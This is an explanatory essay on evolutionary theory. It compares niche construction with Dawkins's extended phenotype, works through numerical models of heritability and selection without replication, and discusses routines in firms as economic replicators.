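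At the second locus, allele A does better than allele a when the resource is plentiful, and a does better when it is scarce. For simplicity, suppose each animal has only one copy of each gene. A has fitness 1 + 0.2*R* and a has fitness 1 + 0.2(1 − *R*), so they are equally fit at *R* = 0.5. Nine-tenths of the resource lasts from one generation to the next, and the animals add 0.1 when all of them build and nothing when none do. There is no other natural renewal or destruction.

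Now start with no resource and with A at a frequency of one-half. All the animals build for 30 generations and then stop. (In the real model the building allele spreads gradually, but an abrupt start and stop make the delays easier to see.)

| Generation | Are animals building? | Resource, *R* | Frequency of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| 14 | Yes | 0.77 | 0.51 |
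| 30 | Yes, for the last time | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 36 | No | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| 50 | No | 0.12 | 0.81 |

For the first six generations of building, A becomes rarer because there is still too little of the resource, even though building will eventually favour A. Because of this time lag, A needs 14 generations to regain its starting frequency. After the animals stop building, A goes on spreading for another six generations because the resource their ancestors made has not yet run down. Laland and colleagues call this evolutionary momentum. The stored resource also makes a settled population harder to change, so a new source of selection has to act for longer or more strongly, an effect they call inertia.

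The delays come from the resource's persistence. If none of it lasted from one generation to the next, and *R* equalled the share of animals building, A would begin to spread as soon as building started and decline as soon as it stopped. If 99 per cent lasted, and the animals added 0.01 a generation, *R* would take 69 generations to pass one-half. As a natural example of a long-lasting resource, Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (2005), in *On the Breadth and Significance of Niche Construction*, mention peat from bog mosses, which can persist for hundreds or thousands of years after the moss dies.

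In the model, a harmful allele can also spread. Suppose A reduces its carriers' fitness by 10 per cent, whatever the resource level. A disappears where nobody builds, but where everybody has been building for a long time, *R* is close to 1, A's fitness relative to allele a is about 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and A takes over. *An introduction to niche construction theory* lists this among the model's main predictions, along with lags, momentum, inertia, cycles and sudden large responses to selection.

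These results depend on the assumption of an infinite population with no spatial structure, so that every animal benefits equally from the resource. An animal with the building allele therefore has no advantage over a neighbour without it. The allele has to spread for some other reason, and the resource then changes selection at a different locus. Dawkins's condition leaves out this kind of effect.

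A beaver's pond, by contrast, benefits the family that built it much more than it benefits beavers on another river. The model in *Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients* runs on a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each with one individual and its own supply of the resource, so that construction has local effects. Laland and Sterelny cite work by Silver and Di Paolo in which a building allele has no direct advantage but spreads along with alleles at the other locus that do well in the constructed environment, because it becomes associated with them.

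How often these delays occur in wild populations is a separate question. Laland and Sterelny suggest experiments that cancel or strengthen a population's niche construction, and comparisons of related species to see whether the responding trait evolved after the constructing one. They also give a suggestive example from aphids, which cause their host plants to put more of the amino acid cysteine into the sap. The bacteria that live inside aphids have a gene for making cysteine, and in some of them it has broken down, apparently because the aphids' effect on the plant removed the selection that maintained it.

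### One dam, two accounts

Both theories apply easily to a single dam, and the differences are easiest to see effect by effect.

| Effect of the dam | Extended phenotype | Niche construction |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper water protects the builders, so alleles for better dams spread | An adaptation of those alleles | Niche construction that favours the constructor |
| Life in a pond favours beavers with other useful traits, such as better swimming | Ordinary selection in an environment that happens to contain a pond | Selection that beavers have redirected |
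| Plants and insects of still water replace those of running water | A consequence of the dam, but not part of the beaver's phenotype | Selection that beavers have redirected in other species |
| Young beavers grow up in their parents' pond | The parents' alleles benefiting copies in their young | Ecological inheritance |

The accounts in the first row agree on every fact. An allele for building a better dam spreads because beavers that carry it leave more offspring. Laland and Sterelny grant that this description has the advantage of treating dams like adaptations inside the body. But they object that it leaves out the dam's effects on nutrient flow, plant decay and the plants along the banks, which must in turn affect selection on many other beaver traits.

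Biologists can study these further effects within Dawkins's theory. A trait that helps beavers in ponds has its own alleles, and in the gene's-eye view the pond is part of those alleles' environment, just as an A allele was part of the environment of S in sickle-cell anaemia. Laland and Sterelny agree that biologists can often study this feedback with conventional tools, such as models of habitat choice or of a mother's effects on her young, but they object that the usual approach gives biologists little reason to look for it.

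### The 2004 exchange

In 2004, the journal *Biology and Philosophy* published papers on *The Extended Phenotype* by three critics, with a reply from Dawkins. In *Extending the extended phenotype*, Laland made two main criticisms, which the 2005 paper repeats. He argued that effects outside the body evolve differently from other adaptations, because they carry over from one generation to the next and produce lags and momentum. He thought it a more fundamental problem that Dawkins encouraged biologists to treat only adaptations as important in evolution, although by-products can have effects just as large.

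J. Scott Turner, who works on termites, approached the subject as a physiologist. He had argued in a book four years earlier that structures such as termite mounds act as organs outside the body. A mound helps regulate a colony's air and moisture, much as lungs and kidneys do for a single animal. On this view the mound matters because it keeps conditions steady for the colony, and which alleles affected its shape is a secondary question. The philosopher and geneticist Eva Jablonka moved further from Dawkins. In *From replicators to heritably varying phenotypic traits* (2004), she argued that the theory should start from traits that vary and are passed on, and from whole organisms that reproduce, rather than from replicators. She thought this would better fit what biologists know about development and give organisms a more active part in evolution. But she doubted that anyone would have developed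 the approach without Dawkins's challenge.

In his reply, *Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended*, Dawkins insisted on his condition about alleles and objected to using "niche construction" for two different things. In his view, beavers construct a niche because selection has favoured the alleles behind the dam for the dam's effects. He thought the bacteria that first filled the air with oxygen only changed the niches of other organisms, since the oxygen was a waste product. *Multiple routes to adaptation*, a page by advocates of niche construction, says that he regarded the evolutionary effects of construction as fully explained by prior natural selection.

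Dawkins's distinction between constructing a niche and merely changing it is a good one, and some writers sympathetic to his critics agreed with it. In a review of the 2003 book, Sterelny separated animals that control part of their environment from those that just affect it. He compared the usual result of an organism's life to the state of a pub after a brawl, which nobody controlled. The philosopher Samir Okasha thought that if photosynthetic bacteria construct niches, they do so in a quite different sense from beavers.

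In their 2005 reply, Laland and colleagues accepted that only adaptations acquire elaborate structure like that of a weaverbird's nest, but denied that adaptations matter more than by-products. Their best example is a snail in the Negev desert that eats lichens growing under the surface of limestone and has to grind up the rock to reach them. The snails turn about a tonne of rock per hectare into soil each year, enough to affect the whole desert ecosystem. Eating lichen is the adaptation, and its ecological effects are trivial, while the soil is a by-product on which other species depend. The example seems to answer the suggestion that by-products are minor, but it does not answer Dawkins's own point that nobody should explain the soil as something snail genes exist to produce.

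### Is niche construction a process of its own?

Besides seeking recognition for neglected effects, Odling-Smee and colleagues claimed in their book that niche construction is "a second major participant in evolution" after natural selection, and that evolutionary theory needs reformulating. Manning and Godfray (2004), who quote these claims in their review *Niche Markets*, call them "bold claims indeed."

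Critics reply that niche construction is too broad a category to be a process. Why Evolution Is True's *Niche construction* (2017), a post that summarises a critical paper, argues that almost any evolutionary change would qualify. For example, an animal that evolves to eat more efficiently uses up its food faster and so changes its environment. Biologists have also long studied such feedback under other names. The orchid with a very long nectar spur and the moth that pollinates it change the selection on each other, which is ordinary coevolution.

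The advocates answer that organisms, unlike a volcano, change the world systematically. *Why is niche construction contentious?* argues that living things must do work on their surroundings to keep their bodies in order, and that random work would not achieve this. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the effects on selection are also systematic. The Negev snail needs to break rock to eat, but its need for food doesn't make the resulting soil good or bad for snails.

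Mutation, migration and chance can each change allele frequencies without selection. A beaver dam changes them mostly by altering which beavers survive, as a cold winter or a new predator would. In that respect, the critics seem right that niche construction is a cause of selection and not an alternative to it.

But a pond, unlike a cold winter, depends on how many beavers carry which alleles. If the resource in the two-locus model vanished every generation, A's fitness would depend on how many animals were currently building, and so on the current alleles. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, as in the hawk-dove game. When the resource lasts, the current alleles are no longer enough to predict what happens next. In the table, the animals are building at both generation 6 and generation 30, but A has been losing ground for six generations in the first case and spreads strongly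 in the second, because the animals inherited different amounts of the resource. Predicting the population therefore requires measuring the resource as well as the alleles. This is a good reason to give the resource its own variable, though calling this a "process" may be an overstatement.

Dawkins can still say that earlier selection explains where the resource came from. This is plausible for dams, but much less so for behaviour that spreads by learning. People who kept cattle and drank milk changed selection on their own genes, and alleles that let adults digest milk became common. Nobody supposes that an allele for dairy farming had to spread first. Selection made people able to learn, but it did not determine that they would learn dairying rather than something else, so one would not have predicted the change from the history of alleles alone. Laland and colleagues stress that this is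 not Lamarckian, because the alleles still change by selection, though in an environment that people have altered.

Recent work has applied niche construction to units that do not reproduce. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026), in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, simulated two types of unit, A and B, in a grid of small environments. The environment produces the units, and each unit makes it more likely that the environment will later produce others of its type. All the units die at regular intervals, so only their effects on the environment carry over. The better constructors still became more common, and strong construction could outweigh a competitor's greater durability.

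Papale and colleagues conclude that selection requires "memory", by which they mean stability in the mix of types in a population, and that inheritance from parents is only one source of it. The model shows that other sources are possible in principle, but it is less informative about how likely they are, because the researchers programmed in the rule that A's change the environment in favour of A's. They also left out mutation, so the model does not show how such a system could build up new adaptations, the problem that led Williams and Dawkins to insist on durable genes.

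### Words and facts

Some of the argument is about classification. Wells, in *The extended phenotype(s)*, writes that extended phenotype theory groups an animal's artefacts with its genes, while niche construction theory puts them in its environment. The same choice arises with parasites. *Behavioural manipulation of insect hosts by Baculoviridae* describes the climbing caterpillar as a case of niche construction, with the caterpillar as the niche that the virus alters. Two years earlier, Hoover and colleagues had called it an extended phenotype. Under either description, caterpillars infected with a virus without *egt* should die lower down, so the experiment could not have decided between them.

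Whether a pond is "inherited" is also largely a question of wording. So is whether the interactor is the beaver alone or the beaver together with its lodge, as long as everyone agrees on the dams' measurements and the number of young. Hull's definition allows either answer, since a beaver family and its dam may succeed or fail as a unit.

Other disagreements are empirical. If most changes to the environment disappear within a generation, or if their effects on other traits are weak, the two-locus model's delays will be rare and Dawkins's simpler account will miss little. If large by-products such as the snails' soil often redirect selection, a biologist who looks only for adaptations will miss important causes. Advocates of niche construction seem to have shown that such effects exist and can be large for ecology. It is harder to show that they commonly change the course of evolution, because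 that requires measuring both the environmental change and selection on the species that live with it.

The theories also differ over what would explain a good fit between an organism and its surroundings. Dawkins would look for alleles that spread because of their effects. A niche constructionist would also ask whether the organism moved to suitable surroundings or made them suitable. According to Turner's work, earthworms are poorly built for life on land, but their burrowing makes it easier for them to draw water out of the soil. Selection has not adapted their bodies better to dry ground largely because the worms have made the ground less dry, an explanation that a study of their bodies alone would miss.

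## Selection without exact copies: body size, burrows and immune cells

Dawkins and Hull disagreed about whether an asexual insect can be a replicator, but both thought that evolution by selection needs something that passes on its structure accurately. If offspring only have to resemble their parents, as in Lewontin's three conditions, accurate copying is just one way to meet that requirement, and selection might act on populations in which nothing replicates.

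### Two parents and seven offspring

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a made-up example in which asexual creatures come in two sizes, 0.75 and 1, in equal numbers. The larger ones leave more offspring, and nothing in the environment affects size.

| Parent's size | Sizes of its offspring | Average of its offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.90 |

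Larger parents have larger offspring on average, but only slightly. Heritability measures how strong this tendency is. Biologists plot the average size of each parent's offspring against the parent's size (or, in sexual species, the average size of the two parents) and take the slope of the best-fit line. Here the parents differ by 0.25 and the offspring averages by 0.05, so the heritability is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2.

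The parents' average size is 0.875. The seven offspring have a total size of 6.15, so their average is about 0.879. Selection caused this tiny rise. If both parents had left the same number of young, with the same family averages, the overall average would have stayed at 0.875.

Two of the larger parent's offspring happen to match it, but the result does not depend on this. If they had been 0.9 and 1.1 instead, no offspring would have been a copy of its parent, and the averages would not have changed.

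Even a heritability of 1 does not require copies. In another version of the example, the smaller parent has offspring of sizes 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the larger has two of size 0.75 and two of size 1.25. Each family's average equals its parent's size, so the slope is 1. The population's mean rises to about 0.893, just as it would with perfect copying, although none of the larger parent's offspring is the same size as its parent.

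Godfrey-Smith concluded in 2000 that replicators are not strictly necessary for evolution by natural selection. In 2009 he described the replicator analysis as a special case of the classical analysis that Lewontin summarised. Resemblance is relative on the classical view, and Nanay (2009), in *Replication without replicators*, quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that any degree of similarity short of 100 per cent will be enough in some populations and too little in others.

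Heritability does not guarantee change, though. If something had made all seven offspring 0.0036 smaller, the slope would still have been 0.2, but the average would have stayed at 0.875.

### Mixing selection with something else

The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat replied in 2019 that change of this kind is not due to selection alone. When offspring differ from their parents, another source adds new variation to the population, and he suggests treating this as a form of mutation. On this view, an account in terms of replicators describes what selection would do if it acted alone.

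The example shows how much difference this makes. If all the offspring had matched their parents, the average would have risen by 0.0179. Instead, the smaller parent's young were on average 0.1 larger than their parent, and the larger parent's young were 0.1 smaller. Because the larger parent had more young, the net effect was to reduce the average by 0.0143, leaving a rise of 0.0036. Animal breeders use the same rule:

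*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is the change selection would produce with perfect inheritance, *h*² is heritability, and *R* is the change breeders get. With a heritability of 0.2, imperfect inheritance cancels four-fifths of selection's effect.

Bourrat and Godfrey-Smith agree on these numbers. Bourrat seems right that exact copying isolates the effect of selection, much as ignoring air resistance isolates the effect of gravity. But selection still made the creatures here larger without exact copying, just as gravity still makes an object fall through air.

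Williams and Dawkins cared more about changes that accumulate over many generations, though, and the example doesn't show whether its gain would last. Suppose the average size of a parent's offspring is always 0.7 plus a fifth of the parent's size, which fits both families in the table. Offspring would then fall back towards 0.875 in every generation, and the population's average would stay within a few thousandths of that however long selection went on. If offspring instead fell back towards the population's current average, each gain would be permanent, and a hundred gains of 0.0036 would add 0.36, making the typical creature larger than any in the original population.

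Breeders' gains often last because genes keep their structure while selection makes some of them more common. Godfrey-Smith agrees that this makes replicators very important, but he thinks their importance is a fact about life on Earth and not part of what selection is. He cites the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who argue that, given how chemistry works, probably only the template copying of DNA and RNA lets organisms reliably pass on a huge, open-ended range of states. The only comparably powerful system they could find was human language.

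### Inheritance with no single thing to copy

To show how heredity could work without a clear replicator, Godfrey-Smith imagined an organism that uses its parents' DNA to make proteins and then breaks the DNA down. The proteins run the body for the rest of the organism's life and then serve as the pattern for new DNA. No known organism does this, and it would violate Crick's rule that sequence information does not pass from protein to DNA.

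A change to either the DNA or the protein would reach the next generation, so the organism would have heredity. But if both the DNA and the protein are replicators, we have counted one line of inheritance twice. Godfrey-Smith suggests treating them as one replicator that alternates between two forms. This becomes harder as more forms and outside influences enter the cycle, until we can say only that the whole network somehow passes on differences.

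Some birds learn their song from a parent. The sound of the parent's song produces a structure in the young bird's brain, which the bird then uses to sing. An error at either stage can pass to the next generation of singers. Godfrey-Smith thinks such songs are good candidates for replicators, but less clear ones than genes.

Nanay argues that selection does require replication, but that what must be copied is a property rather than an entity. He discusses a population in which an expensive vaccine makes rich people more likely to survive, and in which the rich leave their money to their children. Being rich spreads although no gene is responsible. Critics had used such cases to argue that selection doesn't require replication, but Nanay can reply that the property of being rich is copied even if no particular object is.

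That works well for money and birdsong, but less well for the creatures in the table. None of the smaller parent's offspring has a size of 0.75, so the copied property would have to be something vaguer, such as being fairly small. Whether such a property is copied depends on how finely we describe sizes, a problem that also arose with the stick insect.

### Reproducers

The American philosopher James Griesemer proposed replacing the replicator with the reproducer. A reproducer makes new things of its kind from parts of itself, and these can then develop until they can reproduce too. The offspring need not be similar to the parent, but they must contain some of its material, as when a bacterium splits in two or a stick insect lays an egg with membranes, proteins and DNA from her body.

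Griesemer argues for overlap because a copy is useless unless it can develop. A photocopied page cannot make another page, and it is hard to see how a parent could give its offspring the ability to develop without passing on some working machinery. In his scheme, replication is a specialised kind of reproduction that appeared only after organisms had evolved mechanisms for coding.

Retroviruses, the group that includes HIV, are the main problem for this requirement. A retrovirus carries its genes as RNA. Inside a cell, an enzyme copies the RNA into DNA, and the cell later uses the DNA to make RNA and coats for new viruses. None of the parent's RNA or coat has to end up in the offspring. Godfrey-Smith objects that Griesemer's framework would leave us unable to describe how such a virus evolves. He says that parasites can skip the usual steps because another organism has the machinery for reproduction.

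In 2014, Griesemer replied that Godfrey-Smith had read too much into the requirement, and that his main concern was that parents cause their offspring. That reading would count retroviruses as reproducers, but it gives up most of what made the reproducer distinctive, since a page on a photocopier also helps to cause its copy.

Godfrey-Smith's own scheme has no requirement of overlap. He divides reproducers into three kinds according to what does the work:

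- Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, reproduce mainly with their own machinery, using energy and raw materials from outside.
- Collective reproducers have parts that can reproduce by themselves. A mouse is one, since its cells divide.
- Scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and chromosomes, depend on something else to reproduce them, or get reproduced as part of a larger unit.

Lewontin objected that genes do not copy themselves, but viruses don't either, and they still evolve. The mouse's *t* haplotype is a scaffolded reproducer, meaning that it relies on something else to copy it, in this case the cells of the mouse, which is a collective reproducer. The haplotype spreads by interfering with how the mouse passes on its chromosomes.

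### Central and marginal Darwinian populations

If selection does not need exact copies, many things satisfy Lewontin's conditions to some extent. In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith called any collection of things that vary, inherit some of the variation and differ in reproduction a "Darwinian population" in the minimal sense. Paradigm cases are the much smaller set where selection can produce complex new adaptations. Marginal cases only roughly meet even the minimal conditions.

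He used several measures to compare them. The table lists the main ones, with examples of populations that would score low.

| Measure | What it describes | A low-scoring example |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (*H*) | How reliably offspring take after their parents | The creatures with a heritability of 0.2 |
| Abundance of variation (*V*) | How much the members differ | A colony of nearly identical bacteria |
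| Competition (*α*) | How far one member's success reduces another's | Bacteria in more broth than they can use |
| Continuity (*C*) | Whether similar members have similar fitness | Organisms in which almost any small change is fatal |
| Intrinsic character (*S*) | How far success depends on what members are like and not on where they happen to be | Identical seeds, of which some land on soil and others on rock |

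Continuity matters because selection usually reaches a complicated design through small steps, which it cannot do if the organisms one step away all die. When continuity is low and reproductive success depends little on organisms' intrinsic character, changes in the population look more like the results of chance.

On this view, a replicator is something with very high fidelity of heredity. Exact copying is therefore important, but selection doesn't require it. By these measures, accurate copying also isn't enough to make a central case of selection. If people photocopy two documents only because they were lying nearest to the machine, selection will not improve either document, however accurate the copies are.

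It is not always clear whether a collection of parts reproduces or just grows and splits, so Godfrey-Smith used three further measures for collective reproducers: how narrow the bottleneck between generations is (*B*), whether some parts specialise in reproduction (*G*), and how far the parts depend on one another (*I*). A mouse scores high on all three, while a herd of buffalo that occasionally divides scores low. The mouse grows from one fertilised cell, only its germ cells produce offspring, and its organs cannot live separately.

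The bottleneck matters because a mutation in a fertilised egg reaches every cell of the animal that grows from it, so animals differ from one another much more than cells within one animal do. Breeding groups of house mice are more like a herd than an animal, although a group that starts from one pair passes through a narrow bottleneck. Comparing groups in this way seems more useful than asking whether they are vehicles, because it shows what would make them better or worse at evolving adaptations of their own.

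The scheme is less helpful when the scores conflict. For example, it does not specify how much variation would make up for poor inheritance, and there may be no general answer. Several later writers also reject its assumption that central cases need reproduction.

### Selfish burrows or genes for burrowing

Another response to the narrowness of the replicator concept is to count more things as replicators. In *The extended replicator*, Sterelny, Smith and Dickison (1996) agreed with Dawkins that replicators have a special role in building organisms, but denied that genes are the only replicators. They included anything that contributes to an organism's development and is adapted for making later generations resemble earlier ones. They required a copy to come from a process whose biological function is to preserve function, and to be able to give rise to further copies.

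Learned birdsong fits, and so do useful microbes that parents pass to their young. Some animals also learn the features of their birthplace and later choose a similar place to breed, so each generation grows up in the same kind of habitat.

Burrows are the most awkward example. An animal's genes influence the kind of burrow it digs, but if its descendants keep using it, they also inherit features of the burrow that aren't passed on through DNA. Sterelny and colleagues call the burrow an extended replicator, whereas Dawkins would call it part of the extended phenotype of the genes for digging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two approaches are so general that any case described in the terms of one can be redescribed in the terms of the other.

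Some questions about burrows remain empirical under this redescription. Suppose a researcher adds a second exit to a burrow. If the young that grow up there later dig burrows with two exits elsewhere, a difference in one burrow has caused the same difference in new ones, so the pattern passes Dawkins's test for a replicator. If they dig ordinary burrows with one exit, the pattern fails. If they stay where they are, the burrow has lasted without being copied, like the beaver's dam. Repeated use of a burrow is therefore weaker evidence for an extended replicator than the learning of a song by many young birds.

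Godfrey-Smith agrees that some replicators are not genes, but thinks the requirements about function are too strong. A useless stretch of DNA can pass down a lineage for a very long time, and it would be odd to say that it does not replicate. Requiring copying machinery that evolved for copying also leads to a regress, because if evolution needs replicators, and replicators need machinery that selection has already shaped, evolution could never have started. Sterelny avoids the regress by denying that the earliest evolution needed replicators.

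### The life cycle as the unit

Developmental systems theory, which grew out of the psychologist Susan Oyama's work in the 1980s, goes further and holds that genes have no special role in development, because an organism needs its cellular machinery, its surroundings and often its parents' behaviour just as much. In 1994 the philosopher Paul Griffiths and the psychologist Russell Gray argued that the real replicator is the whole life cycle, and that evolution is the differential replication of life cycles.

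Treating a life cycle as a replicator runs into Williams's argument about Socrates, because recombination makes each life cycle in a sexual population unique. The life cycle of an asexual stick insect might count as a replicator, but that of a particular mouse cannot. Griffiths and Gray allowed a looser sense in which every part that reliably reappears is a replicator. That includes thumbs, stomachs and leaves, and Godfrey-Smith objects that the concept then covers so much that it collapses. Defenders of developmental systems theory have answered that the same objection applies to the extended replicator, because everything they count as replicated also fits its definition.

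Godfrey-Smith thinks the disagreement comes from asking replicators to explain two things. The first is why mice grow into mice at all, which involves the whole life cycle, and the critics are right that genes are only part of the answer. The second is why some mice inherit pale fur and others dark fur, and replicators are useful for explaining differences like this. A mouse needs oxygen as much as it needs its genes, but oxygen does not explain why one litter is pale and another dark. This distinction seems right, and it does not require claiming that genes are more important to the mouse.

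### Antibodies that improve within one body

The creatures in the size example are imaginary, but selection with very inaccurate copying happens in the human body. B cells are white blood cells that make antibodies, proteins that stick to invaders such as viruses. Each B cell makes antibodies of one shape. When a cell's antibodies stick to an invader, the cell divides, and its descendants' antibody genes mutate very quickly.

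Immunologists estimate that roughly one letter in a thousand changes at each division in the parts of the antibody genes that shape the binding site, about a million times the normal rate. Those parts total about 700 letters, so about half of the daughter cells inherit at least one change. Most of the changes do no good, but the few that help the antibody bind more tightly make their cells more likely to survive and divide again. The first antibodies against an infection usually bind weakly, but later ones bind much better.

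Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behavioural scientist Sigrid Glenn argued in 2001 that this case is the closest parallel to ordinary natural selection, though two features seem to disqualify it. The immune system has machinery that produces mutations, whereas selection among animals works alongside machinery that finds and repairs them. The mutated genes are also not in the germ line, so the improvements disappear when the animal dies. In some species mothers pass on some of the immune machinery that past infections produced in them, but the young soon lose it.

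In Dawkins's terms, the antibody genes we inherit are active germ-line replicators, and the mutated versions in our B cells are dead ends. But a line of B cells can last for many cell generations, and adaptation accumulates along it. How long a line must last surely depends on the adaptation. A few weeks is enough to improve an antibody but not to evolve an immune system.

The case shows that selection does not need a low mutation rate, but not that it can do without replicators. A daughter cell with one changed letter out of 700 still has antibody genes that are "largely intact", which is all that Hull requires of a replicator, and the B cell is plainly the interactor.

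Eigen's formula suggests why the high rate has to be confined to a small part of the genome. With one error per thousand letters and a twofold advantage, the longest sequence that selection can maintain is about 690 letters, roughly the length of the mutating stretches. The cell copies the rest of its DNA, billions of letters, with ordinary accuracy. B cells also stop mutating at the high rate once they become long-lived memory cells.

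### Where the first replicators came from

Dawkins wrote that life and evolution began when a molecule gained the ability to copy itself. In *Selection without replicators*, Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave object that this leaves the first replicator unexplained. Short chains of RNA or DNA do very little by themselves, and modern cells need elaborate enzymes to copy them. If selection cannot begin until accurate copying exists, it must have appeared by accident, which they call a "scientific miracle".

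Wilkins and colleagues propose that selection began among autocatalytic reactions, in which the product speeds up the reaction that makes it. Such reactions can join into networks. When ingredients are limited, networks whose molecules last longer and capture more of the ingredients crowd out the others. At this stage, no molecule specialised in carrying information while others did the chemistry, so the division between replicators and interactors did not apply. Molecules like RNA took on the role of genes later, as a result of selection. They conclude that the division is sufficient for Darwinian evolution but not necessary.

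They say their proposal is very general and does not set out the chemistry in full, so it is an argument about what is possible more than a history of early life. They also say that autocatalytic molecules assemble copies of themselves "with some degree of accuracy". Dawkins ranked replicators from good to poor, so he could call these very poor ones.

Models in which offspring do not resemble their parents at all are a harder test for Dawkins's view. The simplest case has no reproduction. Suppose there are a thousand molecules each of two types, and every hour 10 per cent of the stable type and 50 per cent of the unstable type break down. After five hours there are 590 stable molecules and 31 unstable ones, and after ten hours 349 and 1. The stable type has gone from half the population to nearly all of it, but the population is dying out. Dawkins accepted this kind of selection in 1976,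 when he called the survival of the fittest a special case of the "survival of the stable".

Now suppose that new molecules replace all those that break down, and that every new molecule is equally likely to be of either type, whichever type produced it. Offspring no longer resemble their parents more than they resemble other molecules. The stable type still increases because its members last longer, but only to five-sixths of the population. At that point equal numbers of each type break down, because 10 per cent of the stable molecules is the same number as 50 per cent of the unstable ones. Several philosophers have used models of this kind to argue that even heritability is not strictly necessary for selection.

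In 2014 Bourrat reported computer simulations in which populations that start with no heritability tend to evolve towards replication, provided small random mutations can raise or lower the accuracy of inheritance. This may be because a stable molecule that usually produces other stable molecules will have longer-lasting descendants than one that produces either type at random, so the tendency to breed true spreads along with stability. If early chemistry worked this way, selection produced accurate copying, which then allowed selection to achieve far more.

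### Selection by persistence

In 2023, Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and their colleagues tried to extend selection without reproduction to systems as different as minerals and stars, calling it "selection for function". If a system's parts keep forming new arrangements, those that last longer than others will accumulate. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (2026), Thomas, Hamant and colleagues ask how useful the idea is in biology, with examples that include tumours and the films that bacteria form on surfaces.

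They present it as a way of describing systems whose lines of descent are hard to follow, not as a new cause of evolution, and they accept that established theories already explain their biological examples well. They also acknowledge that lasting longer cannot by itself produce cumulative change, because the supply of variants runs out unless something keeps making new ones. Even then, the process mostly filters new arrangements instead of improving on old ones.

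The idea has one clear advantage for explaining the origin of life. Eigen's limit sets a minimum accuracy only for things that copy a template, so it doesn't constrain a network that just persists. Thomas and colleagues cite experiments in which mixtures of molecules that were repeatedly dried and wetted kept some of their patterns from one cycle to the next without replication. But this happened within single mixtures, so the experiments do not show selection between competing ones. Thomas and colleagues also allow for the opposite history, in which a rare and fragile molecule that could copy itself overtook more stable ones that could not.

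They suggest that interactors may have come before replicators, but Hull defined interactors by their effect on replication. Cohesive things could have existed before replication and lasted for different lengths of time, and some of their parts may later have become replicators. Calling those cohesive things interactors extends Hull's term to cover differences in survival as well as in copying.

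## Routines in firms: copied factories and companies founded by former employees

Much of what a firm does stays the same as its employees come and go. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter attributed this to routines, the repeated patterns of action by which an organisation hires staff, sets prices or runs its machines. They proposed that routines play the role in economic change that genes play in biological evolution. Routines are fairly stable and differ from firm to firm, and those of successful firms become more common.

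### Search and growth

Nelson and Winter assumed that firms look for ways to increase profit, but not that they maximise it, as many economists assume. In their model, a firm keeps its routines while profits are satisfactory. When profits fall too low, it searches for better routines by trying small changes to what it already does or by imitating another firm. Profitable firms invest and grow, and unprofitable ones shrink. As the growing firms produce more, prices tend to fall, so firms that were getting by may have to start searching too.

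In a simplified example that separates the two effects, half the capital in an industry belongs to firms whose routine earns 10 per cent a year, half belongs to firms whose routine earns 2 per cent, and all of them reinvest their profits. The table shows what happens if the weaker firms never search, and if firms holding a fifth of the weaker firms' capital copy the better routine each year.

| Year | Share of capital using the better routine, growth only | The same, with imitation |
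|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 62% |
| 5 | 59% | 87% |
| 10 | 68% | 97% |

The better routine spreads slowly through growth alone, even with a fivefold difference in profits. With imitation, it gains 11.5 percentage points in the first year, only about 2 of them from growth. Critics and defenders of economic replicators disagree largely about whether to count the gain from imitation as selection.

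### What a routine is, and how it is copied

Calling routines genes leaves open what corresponds to the organism. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, argued that routines and habits are replicators and that the firm, which competes as a whole, is their interactor.

A habit here means a person's acquired disposition to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. A routine is the equivalent disposition in an organised group, where one person's action cues the next person's. Because a routine is a disposition rather than behaviour, a firm that closes at weekends still has its routines on Sunday, when nobody is carrying them out. A routine can also survive a member's departure, because the others keep giving the same cues and a newcomer learns to respond to them.

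To decide whether routines replicate, Hodgson and Knudsen used four conditions that the anthropologist Robert Aunger had developed from earlier work by Dan Sperber:

- Causation: the source helps to produce the copy.
- Similarity: the copy is like the source in the relevant respects.
- Information transfer: whatever makes the copy like its source comes from that source.
- Duplication: one thing gives rise to two or more.

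When a café opens a second branch and trains the new staff in its way of handling complaints, all four conditions hold. The second branch would not have had the procedure without the first, the two sets of staff respond to complaints alike, they do so because of the training, and both cafés now have the routine. No two of the people involved have the same brain connections, but for habits and routines the similarity is in what people do when the situation arises.

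Information transfer is the easiest condition to fail. Two rival cafés may record their takings in the same way because a tax law requires it, without either having copied the other. Finding the same practice in many firms is therefore not enough to show that it spread from firm to firm.

Hodgson and Knudsen concede that routines are much less durable than genes and are copied much less accurately. They add that organisations may be worse than people at imitation, because people evolved the ability over millions of years and complex organisations are recent. Copying a routine successfully usually takes written instructions and a good deal of personal example and advice.

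### Generative replicators

A photocopied training manual also meets these conditions. Hodgson and Knudsen (2007), in *Information, Complexity and Generative Replication*, wanted to pick out the replicators that could build complex things. They dropped the condition of duplication as unhelpful and added another. A "generative replicator" must be a material thing with a mechanism that responds to signals from its surroundings by producing instructions that guide the development of the interactor. The copy must receive both this mechanism and the ability to replicate from its source.

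Genes meet the stronger test, since a cell uses them to make different proteins in different circumstances. Photocopies, nests and burrows do not, because they contain nothing that turns signals into instructions. Prions, which are misfolded proteins that make normal ones misfold, also fail because they pass on their shape but no such mechanism. Habits meet the test, because a person who acquires one responds to a situation in a new way and can pass the response on. In 2007 Hodgson and Knudsen suggested that routines meet it too, but said they had no space for the details.

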